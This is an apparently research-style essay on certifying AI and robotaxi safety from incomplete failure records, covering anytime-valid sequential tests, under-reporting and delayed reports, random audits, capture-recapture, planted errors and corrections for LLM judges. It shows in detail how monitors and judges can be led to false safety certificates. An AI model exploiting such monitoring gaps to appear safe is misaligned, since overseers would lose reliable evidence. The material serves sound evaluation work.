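Deaths are the hardest outcome to miss, but they are too rare for most comparisons. Human drivers in the study by Teoh and colleagues were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would have included about 1.1 fatal crashes. Waymo had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 33% chance of also having none. Choosing a more serious outcome reduces the error from under-reporting but increases the error from chance.

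Even an outcome that looks objective, such as whether a car was towed, can mean different things for robotaxis and human-driven cars. Robotaxi companies also tow cars that have little damage but cannot resume driving themselves. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which only the other vehicle was. When Jang treated any tow as a sign of severity, reversing crashes made up about ten times as large a share of severe crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. No severe reversing crashes remained when Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle.

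Another way to reduce the problem is to compare events within a single record. In a rear-end crash, one car strikes and the other is struck. If a company is equally likely to report a crash whichever role its car played, the ratio of striking to struck doesn't depend on how likely it is to report. Jang found that driverless cars were the striking vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. Human drivers strike as often as they are struck.

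This comparison fails if a company is less open about crashes in which its own car struck the other vehicle. The written descriptions give some reason for concern. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but Jang's language model identified only seven of these from the company's account. Jang therefore used the recorded points of contact for the main result.

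The ratio would also fall if automated cars braked so abruptly that other drivers kept running into them. The mileage-based rates make that an unlikely explanation for Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that, per mile, its cars rear-ended others 91% less often than human-driven cars did and were rear-ended 40% less often. However, the first figure is based on only two crashes, and the second could be due to chance.

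## Sequential tests that count only reported failures

The zero-failure bound assumes that an analyst chooses the number of uses in advance and looks at the record once. People who run live systems rarely work that way. Reports come in every day, and a developer may stop, audit or update the system at any point. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) notes that ordinary p-values and confidence intervals lose their guarantees under those conditions.

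Checking the results repeatedly gives a developer more chances to declare success by luck. Suppose that a system fails in exactly 1 in 1,000 uses and the record includes every failure. Its developer recalculates the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after each use and plans to announce success the first time the bound drops below 1 in 1,000. By 12,000 uses, the chance of a false announcement is about 14% rather than 5%, and it keeps rising as long as the developer keeps checking. Statisticians have warned about this since the 1940s, but the practice has continued. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference*, cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant.

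An anytime-valid test keeps its error guarantee however often anyone checks the data and whenever they stop. But the guarantee covers only the data that go into the test. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists four things besides safety that could explain a lack of recorded harm: limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting and chance. An anytime-valid test accounts for chance but not for incomplete reporting, which can make the test almost certain to certify a system as safe when it isn't.

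### Building the running score

Ramdas and colleagues explain these tests as a betting game. A sceptic starts with one unit of money and bets on each use of the system against the hypothesis that it is unsafe, meaning that its failure rate p is at least the safety limit p0. The bets are priced so that the sceptic can't expect to gain if the hypothesis is true, so a large gain is evidence against it. Statisticians call the sceptic's wealth over time an e-process.

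To build one for a safety claim, choose a rate q, lower than p0, that the system might plausibly achieve. Start the score at 1 and multiply it after each use:

- by q/p0 if the system failed
- by (1 − q)/(1 − p0) if it did not

Each factor is the probability of that outcome if the failure rate is q, divided by its probability if the rate is p0. The developer certifies the system when the score reaches 20.

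With p0 = 0.001 and q = 0.0005, a failure halves the score, and a use without a failure raises it by about 0.05%. It takes nearly 1,400 failure-free uses to make up for one failure. With no failures, the score reaches 20 after about 6,000 uses.

The test is valid for two reasons. When the failure rate is exactly p0, the average factor is

p0 × q/p0 + (1 − p0) × (1 − q)/(1 − p0) = q + (1 − q) = 1

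so the score does not grow on average. When the rate is higher, the average factor is below 1, because failures are more frequent. The other reason is a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939. If a score starts at 1, never goes negative and does not grow on average, its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. An unsafe system therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever getting a certificate, even if the developer checks after every use and never stops. The uses don't have to be independent. It is enough that each one, given everything that came before, has at least a p0 chance of failing.

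According to *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026), a test with a fixed schedule of looks can be more powerful than one that allows checking at any time. In this example, though, the test needs 6,000 clean uses rather than the zero-failure bound's 3,000 because of the choice of q. With q = 0, about 3,000 clean uses would be enough, but a single failure would multiply the score by zero, and it would stay at zero whatever the later evidence. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and advise against it.

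### When the score misses most failures

Now suppose that the system fails in 0.2% of uses, twice the limit, and that only a fifth of its failures reach the record (p = 0.002 and a = 0.2). The score halves for one failure in five. The other four count as good uses and raise it. Reports arrive at a rate of a × p = 0.0004 per use, so the average change in the logarithm of the score is

0.9996 × ln(0.9995/0.999) + 0.0004 × ln(0.5) ≈ 0.00050 − 0.00028 = 0.00022 per use

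The score reaches 20, whose logarithm is about 3, after roughly 13,400 uses on average. By then the system has failed about 27 times, and users have reported five of those failures. If the record had included all 27, the score would typically have fallen below 1/100,000.

A safe system can take longer to pass than this unsafe one. If a system fails once in 2,000 uses and every failure enters the record, it needs about 19,500 uses on average to reach 20.

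Whether the score tends to grow depends on the reported rate. Call that rate x. Growth and shrinkage balance when

(1 − x) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p0)) = x × ln(p0/q)

x ≈ 0.00050 / (0.00050 + 0.693) ≈ 0.00072

The score will eventually reach 20 if there are fewer than 0.00072 reports per use. If a is 0.2, that happens for any failure rate below 0.0036, which is 3.6 times the limit. For the system in the example, false assurance is inevitable if a is below 0.36.

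Collecting more data makes the mistake more certain:

| Uses | Failures, on average | Reports, on average | Chance of a false certificate by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 12 | 2.4 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 4 | 34% |
| 20,000 | 40 | 8 | 87% |
| 30,000 | 60 | 12 | 97% |
| 50,000 | 100 | 20 | 99.7% |

If every failure were counted, the chance of a false certificate would stay at about 1 in 60,000 however long the test ran. Ville's theorem holds whether the test counts all failures or only reported ones, but anytime validity protects against repeated checking and does not correct for missing failures. The test correctly rejects the hypothesis that the *reported* rate is at least 0.001, since that rate is 0.0004. The developer mistakenly treats this as a conclusion about the actual failure rate.

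Ramdas and colleagues describe ways to adjust q as data come in, or to spread the bet over many values of q, so that the score can grow whenever the counted rate is below p0. This improves the test if the record is complete. But if only a fifth of failures are counted (a = 0.2), the more sensitive test can pass systems with failure rates up to five times the limit, instead of 3.6 times.

A developer could instead publish the number of missed failures that a certificate can withstand. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) works out such statements for leaderboards that rank AI models, where someone may have rigged some of the records. In the running example, each missed failure should have halved the score, so each doubling of the score beyond 20 allows for one more missed failure. After 100,000 uses, the certificate would typically withstand 27 missed failures, but the system would have had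 160. The published statement would be true, but it would reassure only readers who had independent reason to think that users had missed fewer than 28.

### Late reports and fading reports

Delay can cause false assurance even if every failure is eventually reported. Suppose that the time between a failure and its report follows an exponential distribution with an average of 30 days. For failures on any one day, 63% of the reports arrive within 30 days. But 30 days after launch, most of the system's failures are more recent than that. If use is steady, the share of eventual reports that have arrived T days after launch is

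1 − (1 − e^(−T/30)) / (T/30)

This is only 11% after a week, 37% after 30 days, 68% after 90 days and 92% after a year.

The weeks after a launch are therefore the worst time to run the uncorrected test. Suppose the example system gets 2,000 uses a day. By the end of the third day it has had 6,000 uses and 12 failures, but on average only 0.6 reports have arrived, and there is a 56% chance that none has. If none has, the score is already 20 and the developer can announce that the system is safe. Reports that arrive over the following months will lower the score, but only after the announcement has been made.

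For the same reason, the latest weeks of any record look better than they were. *Refining Historical Limits Method to Improve Disease Cluster Detection* describes how New York City's health department searched each Monday for unusual clusters of disease in the previous four weeks. Half of the cases reached the department five days or more after diagnosis, which lowered the latest counts and could hide a cluster. The department therefore analysed the same four weeks again on later Mondays. A developer can do something similar by leaving each use out of the score until it is 90 days old, when 95% of the reports about it would have arrived. This delays the certificate by three months.

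*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) has a quicker solution for delayed audits, in which staff check selected cases and the results come back late. It widens its confidence intervals according to the number of audits still pending, and they remain valid at any time. This works because the operator knows which audits are pending, whereas nobody knows how many user complaints are still to come.

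Comparing two versions of a product is harder still. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) points out that the version can affect which outcomes have arrived by a given date, and that most anytime-valid methods do not account for this. If a new model's errors take longer to surface than the old model's, the new model will look safer for a while even if it isn't.

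Users may also lose the habit of reporting. Suppose that the example system gets 10,000 uses a month and fails 20 times every month. In the first month users report 60% of the failures, and the share halves each month after that:

| Month | Failures | Reports, on average | Typical score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 12 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 20 | 6 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 20 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 20 | 1.5 | 80 |

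The developer certifies the system in the fourth month, although nothing about it has changed. The record would be the same if the failure rate had halved every month and the reporting rate had stayed constant.

### Correcting the limit for under-reporting

The test goes wrong because it counts every use without a report as a success. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that a monitor should distinguish between conditions that hold, are violated or are unknown. A use that produced no report and that nobody checked should count as unknown. If such uses did not change the score, reports could only lower it, and no system could earn a certificate from reports alone.

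More data would not help, because even unlimited data contain no information about the missing outcomes, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains. A certificate therefore needs an assumption about reporting, which the developer should state openly and support with evidence.

The assumed share of failures that enter the record can be a minimum. If there is good evidence, such as an audit, that this share is at least a_min, then a system whose failure rate is at or above the safety limit p0 must produce reports at a rate of at least a_min × p0. The corrected test uses a_min × p0 in place of p0, and sets q below a_min × p0.

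With a_min at 0.2, the limit for reports becomes 0.0002, and q can be 0.0001. A report still halves the score, but a use without a report now raises it by only 0.01%. The unsafe system in the example produces 0.0004 reports per use, twice the corrected limit, so its score shrinks. Its chance of ever getting a certificate is again about 1 in 60,000.

As with the zero-failure bound, the correction multiplies the data required by about 1/a_min, which is five here. A system with no reports needs 30,000 uses to pass instead of 6,000. One that really fails once in 2,000 uses needs about 98,000 on average instead of 19,500.

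Setting a_min too low can also permanently block a safe system. Suppose that users report half of the failures, but the developer only has enough evidence to justify a minimum of 20%. A system that fails once in 2,000 uses will produce 0.00025 reports per use, which is above the corrected limit, and the system has less than a 1% chance of ever passing. Developers of safe systems therefore stand to benefit from better evidence about how many failures users report.

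Since a_min is estimated from data, it may be wrong. A simple way to allow for this is to split the permitted 5% error equally between two steps. The developer establishes with 97.5% confidence that a is at least a_min, and certifies the system at a score of 40 instead of 20. Each step then has at most a 2.5% chance of error. The higher threshold raises the data requirement by 23%, so a system with no reports needs about 37,000 uses.

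The minimum also has to hold the whole time, not just on average. In the example of fading reports, an estimate from the first month would be eight times too high by the fourth. If the complaints form breaks, the corrected score also climbs, though more slowly. It would rise from 1 to 20 over 30,000 uses during which nobody could have complained. A careful monitor would freeze the score whenever the reporting channel might be down.

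Automatic graders need a further correction because they raise false alarms as well as missing failures. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test whether a language model's failure rate is at or above a limit, using another model as the judge. If the judge flags a share TPR of the bad outputs and a share FPR of the good ones, the limit for the rate of flagged outputs is

FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p0

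Without false alarms, this equals TPR × p0, the same correction as before. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the matching formula for estimating the failure rate itself, which subtracts FPR from the share of flagged outputs and divides the result by TPR − FPR.

Feng and colleagues estimate the judge's two error rates from a small set of human-labelled outputs, then make the threshold stricter to allow for errors in those estimates. In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe answers, this kept the false certification rate at about the intended 5%. It also made safe models harder to certify than if the judge's error rates had been known exactly.

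The method suits common failures better than rare ones. Feng and colleagues' main illustration uses a limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 from the judge. Suppose instead that the limit is 1 in 1,000 and a judge catches 80% of failures but wrongly flags 1% of good outputs. It would flag 1.08% of outputs from a system at the limit and 1% from a flawless one. To measure the false-alarm rate with a standard error of 0.02 percentage points, people would have to label about 250,000 good outputs. Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare. People would have much less work if they instead checked every flagged output, which removes the false alarms and leaves only the missed failures to correct for. The test also assumes a fixed sample, so it would need changes to serve as a daily monitor.

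Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, offer a test that does allow continuous checking. It remains valid even if up to a stated share of the data is corrupted in any way. For yes-or-no outcomes, this amounts to subtracting that share from the limit. If a system fails at the limit of 1 in 1,000 and 80% of its failures go unreported, 0.08% of the data is corrupted. The subtraction then gives 0.0002, as the corrected test does. An allowance of 0.1% would use up the entire limit, so no record could certify the system.

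Other recent work combines anytime-valid tests with expert checks. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) presents a method that directs experts to the labels whose correction would change the result most. Its guarantee holds even though earlier findings determine which labels the experts check next. But the method assumes that the experts' verdicts are correct, and the paper acknowledges that they may not be. If experts miss subtle failures, the certificate will again be too favorable.

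### Vaccine surveillance looks for harm

Health agencies have run sequential tests on incomplete records for about 20 years. Leite (2018) found 31 systems that monitored vaccine safety in near real time, most of them in the United States. The most common test was the maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT).

This test starts from the opposite hypothesis, that the vaccine adds no risk. In the procedure described in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, analysts find the level of risk that best fits the data at each look, then compare how likely the data are at that level with how likely they are at no added risk. If the ratio exceeds a threshold fixed in advance, they declare a signal of possible harm. Missing reports make a signal less likely, so real harm may be detected late or never. But they can't produce a false certificate,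 because the absence of a signal doesn't certify anything.

Unreported failures can greatly reduce a sequential test's power. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), a proposal for AI regulation, simulates a monitor that checks an AI system for a rise in its failure rate. When the rate jumped from 2% to 20%, the monitor raised an alarm in all 2,000 simulated runs, after an average of 55 tasks. When it rose to only 8%, the monitor raised an alarm in 45% of runs, after an average of 490 tasks. If only 40% of failures reached the monitor, a jump to 20% would look like a rise to 8%, and the monitor would probably miss more than half of such jumps.

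Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026) adjusted a sequential test for late reports in *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*. They applied MaxSPRT retrospectively to the insurance claims of more than 43 million vaccinated people. Claims can take three months to become available, and sometimes more than six, so the researchers multiplied the number of cases they would expect without added risk by the share of claims that should have arrived by each date. The test gave a signal for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after mRNA vaccines using data up to 30 September 2021, and the authorities recognised the link in March 2022. There was no signal for heart attacks, or for a bowel condition that the researchers included because vaccines should not affect it.

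To avoid false alarms, Jeong and colleagues assumed that claims would arrive in the faster of two past patterns. A faster pattern raises the expected count, so it takes more cases to trigger a signal. Someone who wants to certify safety should assume the slower pattern. Under that assumption, an unsafe system would have produced fewer reports by now, so a short list of reports is weaker evidence of safety.

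More complete recording can also mislead a test for harm. Jeong and colleagues suspect that news of myocarditis from abroad led Korean doctors to diagnose it more often, which would have strengthened the signal. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes a similar problem during the development of the US Vaccine Safety Datalink. In a trial run, an older whooping-cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, although earlier studies had led the team to expect the reverse. The team found that recorded seizures had risen strongly over time, most likely because data collection had improved.

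Records can also change after analysts have used them. Silva and Maro (2026), in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, show that analysts can add late-discovered cases to the next test without causing extra false alarms. Cases that turn out not to be real do more harm. In one of their simulations, three such cases raised the false-alarm rate from about 5% to 17%. They propose setting a margin for these errors before monitoring begins. A margin of three cases brought the rate back to about 5%, but when there were no errors, detecting a real doubling of risk took almost 50% more data.

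For a safety certificate, the roles of the two kinds of error are reversed, because a missed failure can produce a false certificate while a wrongly recorded one only delays certification. The margin would also have to be much larger, since the system in the example had 22 unreported failures by the time it passed.

A test can still detect a large harm when the data contain many errors. *Signal detection of adverse events in medical devices using natural language processing* examined reports of pain after operations with pelvic mesh and simulated 1,000 versions of the data with misclassified reports. The sequential test MaxSPRT signalled in all 1,000, earlier than on the original data in 21% of them and later in 17%.

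### Inspection error in factories

Acceptance sampling in manufacturing is a closer match for safety certification. A buyer inspects a random sample from a batch and accepts the batch if the sample contains no more than a set number of defects. An inspector who misses defects therefore makes bad batches more likely to pass. The 1974 dissertation *Statistically and economically based attribute acceptance sampling models with inspection errors* observed that traditional sampling plans assumed perfect inspection, despite considerable evidence that most inspection is prone to error.

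Suppose a buyer inspects 200 items and accepts the batch if at most one is defective. A batch with 2% defects has a 9% chance of passing. If the buyer misses half the defects, the chance rises to 40%, but it rises no further because the sample size is fixed. A developer who keeps running a sequential test on incomplete reports can raise the chance of a false pass towards 100%.

A factory can also have the same items inspected again. Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini study sampling plans in which several inspectors judge each item and a rule such as majority or unanimity decides the result. The choice of rule matters for the same reason it does when several people review a model's output. With user reports, there is usually no second inspector. A user who believed a wrong answer does not go back to it, and nobody else will read the conversation unless the developer selects it for an audit.

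## Estimating how many failures are missed

A developer can estimate how many failures users never reported, and therefore the ascertainment probability, a, by having experts check randomly chosen outputs. Comparing two incomplete lists of failures, planting known errors or running an automated judge over the logs can give an estimate with less reading, but these methods need assumptions that a random audit avoids.

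### Audit samples

Suppose that a system produces 1,000,000 outputs in a month and users report 60 failures. The developer draws 3,000 outputs at random, and experts find 12 failures. That is a rate of 0.4%, or about 4,000 failures in the month. Users reported 60 of those 4,000, so a, the share of failures that are reported, is about 1.5%.

Another sample might easily have contained eight failures, or 17. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.21% to 0.70%, which corresponds to between 2,100 and 7,000 failures and a value of a between 0.9% and 2.9%. The developer could use 0.9% as a_min in a corrected sequential test. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many checks. A sample of 3,000 measures the failure rate about as precisely in a billion outputs as in a million.

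The estimate depends on how well the experts recognise failures. If they recognise 60% of the failures they read, the true total is nearer 6,700 and a is 0.9%. Meta has people label random samples to measure how often users see content that breaks its rules. It warns that these labellers sometimes miss violations and sometimes flag acceptable content, so it may have two people review the same sample.

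Meta's older statistics show why a company with good automatic detection still needs a random sample. Facebook (2021) said that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems found over 97% before any user reported it. That percentage leaves out every post that neither the systems nor users found. The company conceded that the figure "doesn't tell us what we are missing", and called prevalence, which it measures from samples, its most important metric.

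### Rare harms and risk-weighted samples

An audit of 3,000 outputs is nearly useless for very rare harms. If a harm occurs once in 100,000 outputs, there are ten cases in the month, and the sample has a 97% chance of containing none. A clean sample would show only that there were fewer than about 1,000 cases. Experts would have to check roughly a quarter of all outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. Meta has the same difficulty with violations that people seldom see, and publishes only an upper limit for them.

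Failures that affect a small group of users are hard to measure for a similar reason. *ProxyGuard* (2026) notes that an auditor may have to screen about 25,000 records to collect 500 from a group that makes up 2% of the population.

Experts can find more failures with the same effort if they check risky outputs at a higher rate. The developer gives every output a known chance of selection, which is higher if an automatic score marks it as risky, and then counts each failure found as 1 divided by that chance. Suppose the million outputs contain 100 failures, and the score marks 10,000 outputs as risky, including 80 of the failures. Experts check 2,000 of the risky outputs and 1,000 of the other 990,000. They should find about 16 failures among the risky outputs, each of which counts as five, for an estimate of 80. A simple random sample of 3,000 would contain no failures 74% of the time.

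The 1,000 checks outside the risky group have only a 2% chance of finding any of the remaining 20 failures. If they find one, it counts as 990, so the estimate is right on average but far too high in that sample and somewhat too low in most others. If they find none, there could still be almost 3,000 failures outside the risky group. Risk weighting is therefore a good way to count the failures that the score predicts, but it gives poor evidence that there are few others.

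*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) reduces the effect of a badly calibrated score by dividing outputs into bands and weighting the selection within each band. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system that draws a weighted daily sample of the content a platform's users viewed. A language model labels the sample, and staff check the model against items with known answers.

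### Privacy and cost

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. In most of the conversations in a random audit, nothing went wrong and nobody asked for help, so the users can reasonably object to a stranger reading what they wrote.

A developer can reduce the intrusion by having experts read only a small sample, such as the three outputs in every thousand in the example, using software to remove names and addresses first, and deleting the copies afterwards. But a detailed account of an unusual illness may identify its author even without a name, and removing more detail makes errors harder to judge. An expert can't tell whether a dose recommended for a child is safe if the software has deleted the child's age.

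Asking for consent respects users' wishes but leaves the outputs of those who refuse out of the sample. Suppose that users who agree account for 80% of outputs, and 0.4% of those outputs are failures. The overall failure rate could then be anything from 0.32%, if none of the other outputs are failures, to 20.3%, if all of them are. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives bounds of this kind for outputs that nobody has audited. This uncertainty may still be tolerable, because the overall rate would exceed 1% only if outputs for users who refused failed more than 3.4% of the time, which is over 8.5 times as often as the rest. That seems unlikely unless people refuse because their conversations are about difficult subjects, such as medicine.

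A business customer may forbid the developer from seeing its conversations. The customer could then run the audit itself and share only how many outputs it checked and how many failures it found. Unread conversations are not evidence of success, so if nobody is allowed to read the data, the developer has to make a weaker safety claim.

The time needed to check outputs is a smaller obstacle for common failures than for rare ones. At five minutes per output, 3,000 checks take 250 hours, but they take 3,000 hours if a lawyer needs an hour for each. Searching for a harm that occurs once in 100,000 outputs could take more than 20,000 hours, even at five minutes per output.

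Whether that is too much depends on what a missed failure would cost. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) describe in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* how animal-health authorities can weigh the two by adding the cost of surveillance to the expected cost of a missed infection. For example, if a $25,000 audit lowers the chance of overlooking a $1 million fault from 50% to 10%, it lowers the expected loss by $400,000.

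### Comparing two incomplete lists

Ecologists use capture-recapture to estimate the size of animal populations they can't count directly. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later estimate the total from the share of a second catch that is marked. The same calculation can estimate the total number of failures from the overlap between two lists of failures.

Suppose that users report 80 failures, an automatic monitor flags 120 genuine ones, and 24 failures are on both lists. The monitor found 24 of the users' 80, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all failures, its 120 must be 30% of the total:

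N = 80 × 120 / 24 = 400

The two lists together contain 176 different failures (80 + 120 − 24), so 224 are on neither. The estimate also gives a value of a for each source, 20% for users and 30% for the monitor. With small numbers, analysts usually prefer a version by the statistician Douglas Chapman, which *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses to estimate unreported cases of that disease:

N = (80 + 1) × (120 + 1) / (24 + 1) − 1 ≈ 391

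The 95% interval is about 279 to 503.

This interval allows for chance but not for mistakes in matching the lists. If user reports lack conversation numbers and the analyst overlooks six of the 24 matches, the simple estimate rises from 400 to 533.

A more basic assumption is that a failure on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the other list. In practice users and monitors tend to notice the same obvious failures. Suppose that there are really 1,000 failures:

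| Kind of failure | Total | Reported by users | Flagged by the monitor | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to notice | 300 | 66 | 108 | about 24 |
| Hard to notice | 700 | 14 | 12 | about 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 80 | 120 | 24 |

The lists are unchanged, so the formula still gives 400. Failures that neither source can ever detect are a worse problem because they don't affect any number in the calculation, so the estimate would be the same whether there were 600 of them or 60,000.

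The estimate can also be too high. If users don't bother to report a failure once the monitor has put a warning on it, the overlap between user reports and monitor warnings shrinks, which raises the estimate.

Dependence between sources is common. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* points out that the hospital doctors who code diagnoses for the national database are often the people who notify the other registers. It recommends using at least three sources so that analysts can assess the dependence between two of them. But a third source doesn't remove the need for assumptions. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* cites the view that nobody can directly test whether two sources are independent.

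A recent experiment on AI agents shows how much the choice of sources matters. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, replayed recorded agent sessions while shutting down and restarting the programs that relay the logs. The aim was to count all the agents' actions, not only failures, and a separate program kept the true count. On average, 6.8% of the actions in a run were in no log. Theodoro combined two logs of the agents' traffic with a record of the final state of the files and data they had worked on. The resulting 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. (Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults, and counting those as misses lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%.)

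With only the two traffic logs, the interval contained the true count in 10 of the 277 runs. The same outages had hit both logs, so their overlap was little help in estimating what both had lost. In a simulation, Theodoro also made the logs lose records a fifth more often for actions that left no mark on the final state. The interval then contained the true count only 19% of the time but was barely wider than before, so an analyst would have had no warning. Finding such a problem requires examining how each record is created. For AI failures, a user complaint and an automatic check of a database are a more promising pair than two monitors that read the same text.

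Random sampling solves the problem of dependence, because chance selection can't favour the failures that users notice. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) calls a random sample used in this way an "anchor stream", and the other source can then be as unrepresentative as it likes. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) gives a simple formula for combining the two:

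total failures = reported failures + (unreported failures in the audit) / (share of outputs audited)

In the first example this gives 60 + 12/0.003 = 4,060, almost the same as the estimate from the audit alone, because users reported so few failures. Reports help more when they cover a large share of the failures. If users had reported 3,000 of the 4,000 failures, the audit would be needed only to estimate the other 1,000. With three unreported failures in the sample, the 95% interval would run from about 3,200 to 5,900, compared with 2,100 to 7,000 for the audit alone.

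### Planted failures

A developer can also insert known errors and see how many people or monitors catch. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors and find 40 real ones, they have presumably found 80% of the real ones too. That would mean there were about 50 real errors and the reviewers missed about ten.

Airport X-ray machines routinely test screeners by projecting images of guns, knives and bombs onto pictures of passengers' bags, and in the EU a screener who misses too many must retrain. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one airport caught 88% of these images. But when 51 screeners rated a sample, they judged that 34% of the images contained visual flaws or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats projected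 onto loose items in trays and 8% for those projected onto bags. Screeners also see threats more often in these tests than they otherwise would, which by itself keeps them more alert. They therefore probably catch less than 88% of real weapons.

Several studies of AI have compared planted errors with real ones. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 language models review descriptions of computer hardware for bugs. On the same 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. Mahmud suggests that a planted bug often changes one visible symbol, while a real one sits in plausible-looking code written by a model. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that AI systems for reviewing scientific papers also did worse on real mistakes than on planted contradictions.

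A system can catch far more planted errors than natural ones, so an estimate of missed failures based on planted errors can be much too low. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, tested a system that answers questions from databases and withholds answers it scores as doubtful. They planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, and the system withheld between 70% and 100% of each kind, or 89% on average. It withheld only 179 (43.7%) of the 410 wrong answers that the model had produced by itself. Dividing 179 by the 89% catch rate would give an estimate of about 200 wrong answers in total, half the true number. The system also withheld 35.7% of the correct answers, so even the 43.7% overstates how well it identified wrong ones.

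The result also depends on the source of the planted errors. *FLAWS* (2025) planted errors in scientific papers, and the errors written by GPT-5 were generally harder to find than those written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. A better test uses real past failures that the monitor's designers have never seen. These are probably still too easy to find, since somebody has already found them.

Planting errors in a review queue harms nobody, but giving real users false answers about medicine or law could harm them. A developer can therefore more easily measure how well its monitors and reviewers detect errors than how often the public reports them. Volunteers could agree to receive some wrong answers, but they would then be looking for errors in a way that ordinary users are not.

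### Correcting an automated judge

A language model can check every output for what it costs to check a small share by hand. Meta says in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it is starting to use AI tools to measure prevalence. But a model used as a judge misses some failures and flags some good outputs, so the share it flags is not the failure rate. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), researchers commonly publish this share without correcting it.

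The standard correction dates from 1978 and is named after Rogan and Gladen. It uses the judge's TPR and FPR, the shares of bad and good outputs that it flags. If f is the share of all outputs that it flags, the failure rate is

p = (f − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If a judge with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 2% reviews the million outputs with 4,000 failures, it will flag about 3,200 failures and 19,900 good outputs, or 2.31% of the total. The formula converts this 2.31% back to the true failure rate of 0.4%. To estimate the TPR and FPR, the developer needs a set of outputs that people have labelled. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains the procedure in detail.

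When failures are rare, small errors in those rates can change the estimate a great deal. If the developer believes the false positive rate is 2.2% instead of 2%, the estimate falls from 0.4% to 0.14%. At 1.8% it rises to 0.65%, and at 2.4% it becomes negative.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the correction is also unstable when TPR − FPR is small, and that a judge's error rates measured on one model may not hold for another. On a set of biology questions, one judge's TPR − FPR was 0.09 when it graded answers by Gemma 3 and 0.38 when it graded answers by Qwen 2.5. Using the same error rates for both models on these questions could lead to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. A developer that updates its model should therefore measure the judge's errors again before claiming an improvement.

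Prediction-powered inference uses the judge more cautiously. It starts from the failure rate that experts found in a random sample and adjusts it if the judge's verdicts suggest that the sample was unusual:

estimate = experts' rate + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate on the sample)

The weight λ depends on how well the judge's verdicts match the experts'. Suppose the experts find failures in 0.4% of the sample, and the judge flags 2.6% of the sample but only 2.3% of all outputs. The sample then probably contains slightly more than its share of failures. For this judge the best λ is about 0.14, which lowers the estimate from 0.4% to 0.36%. If the judge were useless, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would stay at about 0.4%, so a bad judge harms the estimate much less than it would with the Rogan-Gladen formula.

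A judge that raises many false alarms helps little, though. In this example, the judge has a false positive rate of 2%, and it makes 3,000 expert checks about as informative as 3,400 would be without it. If the rate were 0.1%, the same 3,000 checks would be about as informative as 7,700.

### When the judge shares the system's blind spots

Experiments confirm that a judge can make the same mistakes as the model it grades. When the two agree on a wrong answer, the judge marks it as correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company.

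Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in answers and asked a model to choose between a reply that fixed the error and one that did not. The model chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it could have fixed the error without help, and 72.2% when it needed user feedback to do so. The researchers also tried a stronger model as the judge on real conversations. It preferred the reply that addressed the user's complaint in only 34% of cases in one test and 54% in another, although the labels for these cases were unreliable. Users may therefore notice problems that the judge does not, even if they report few of them.

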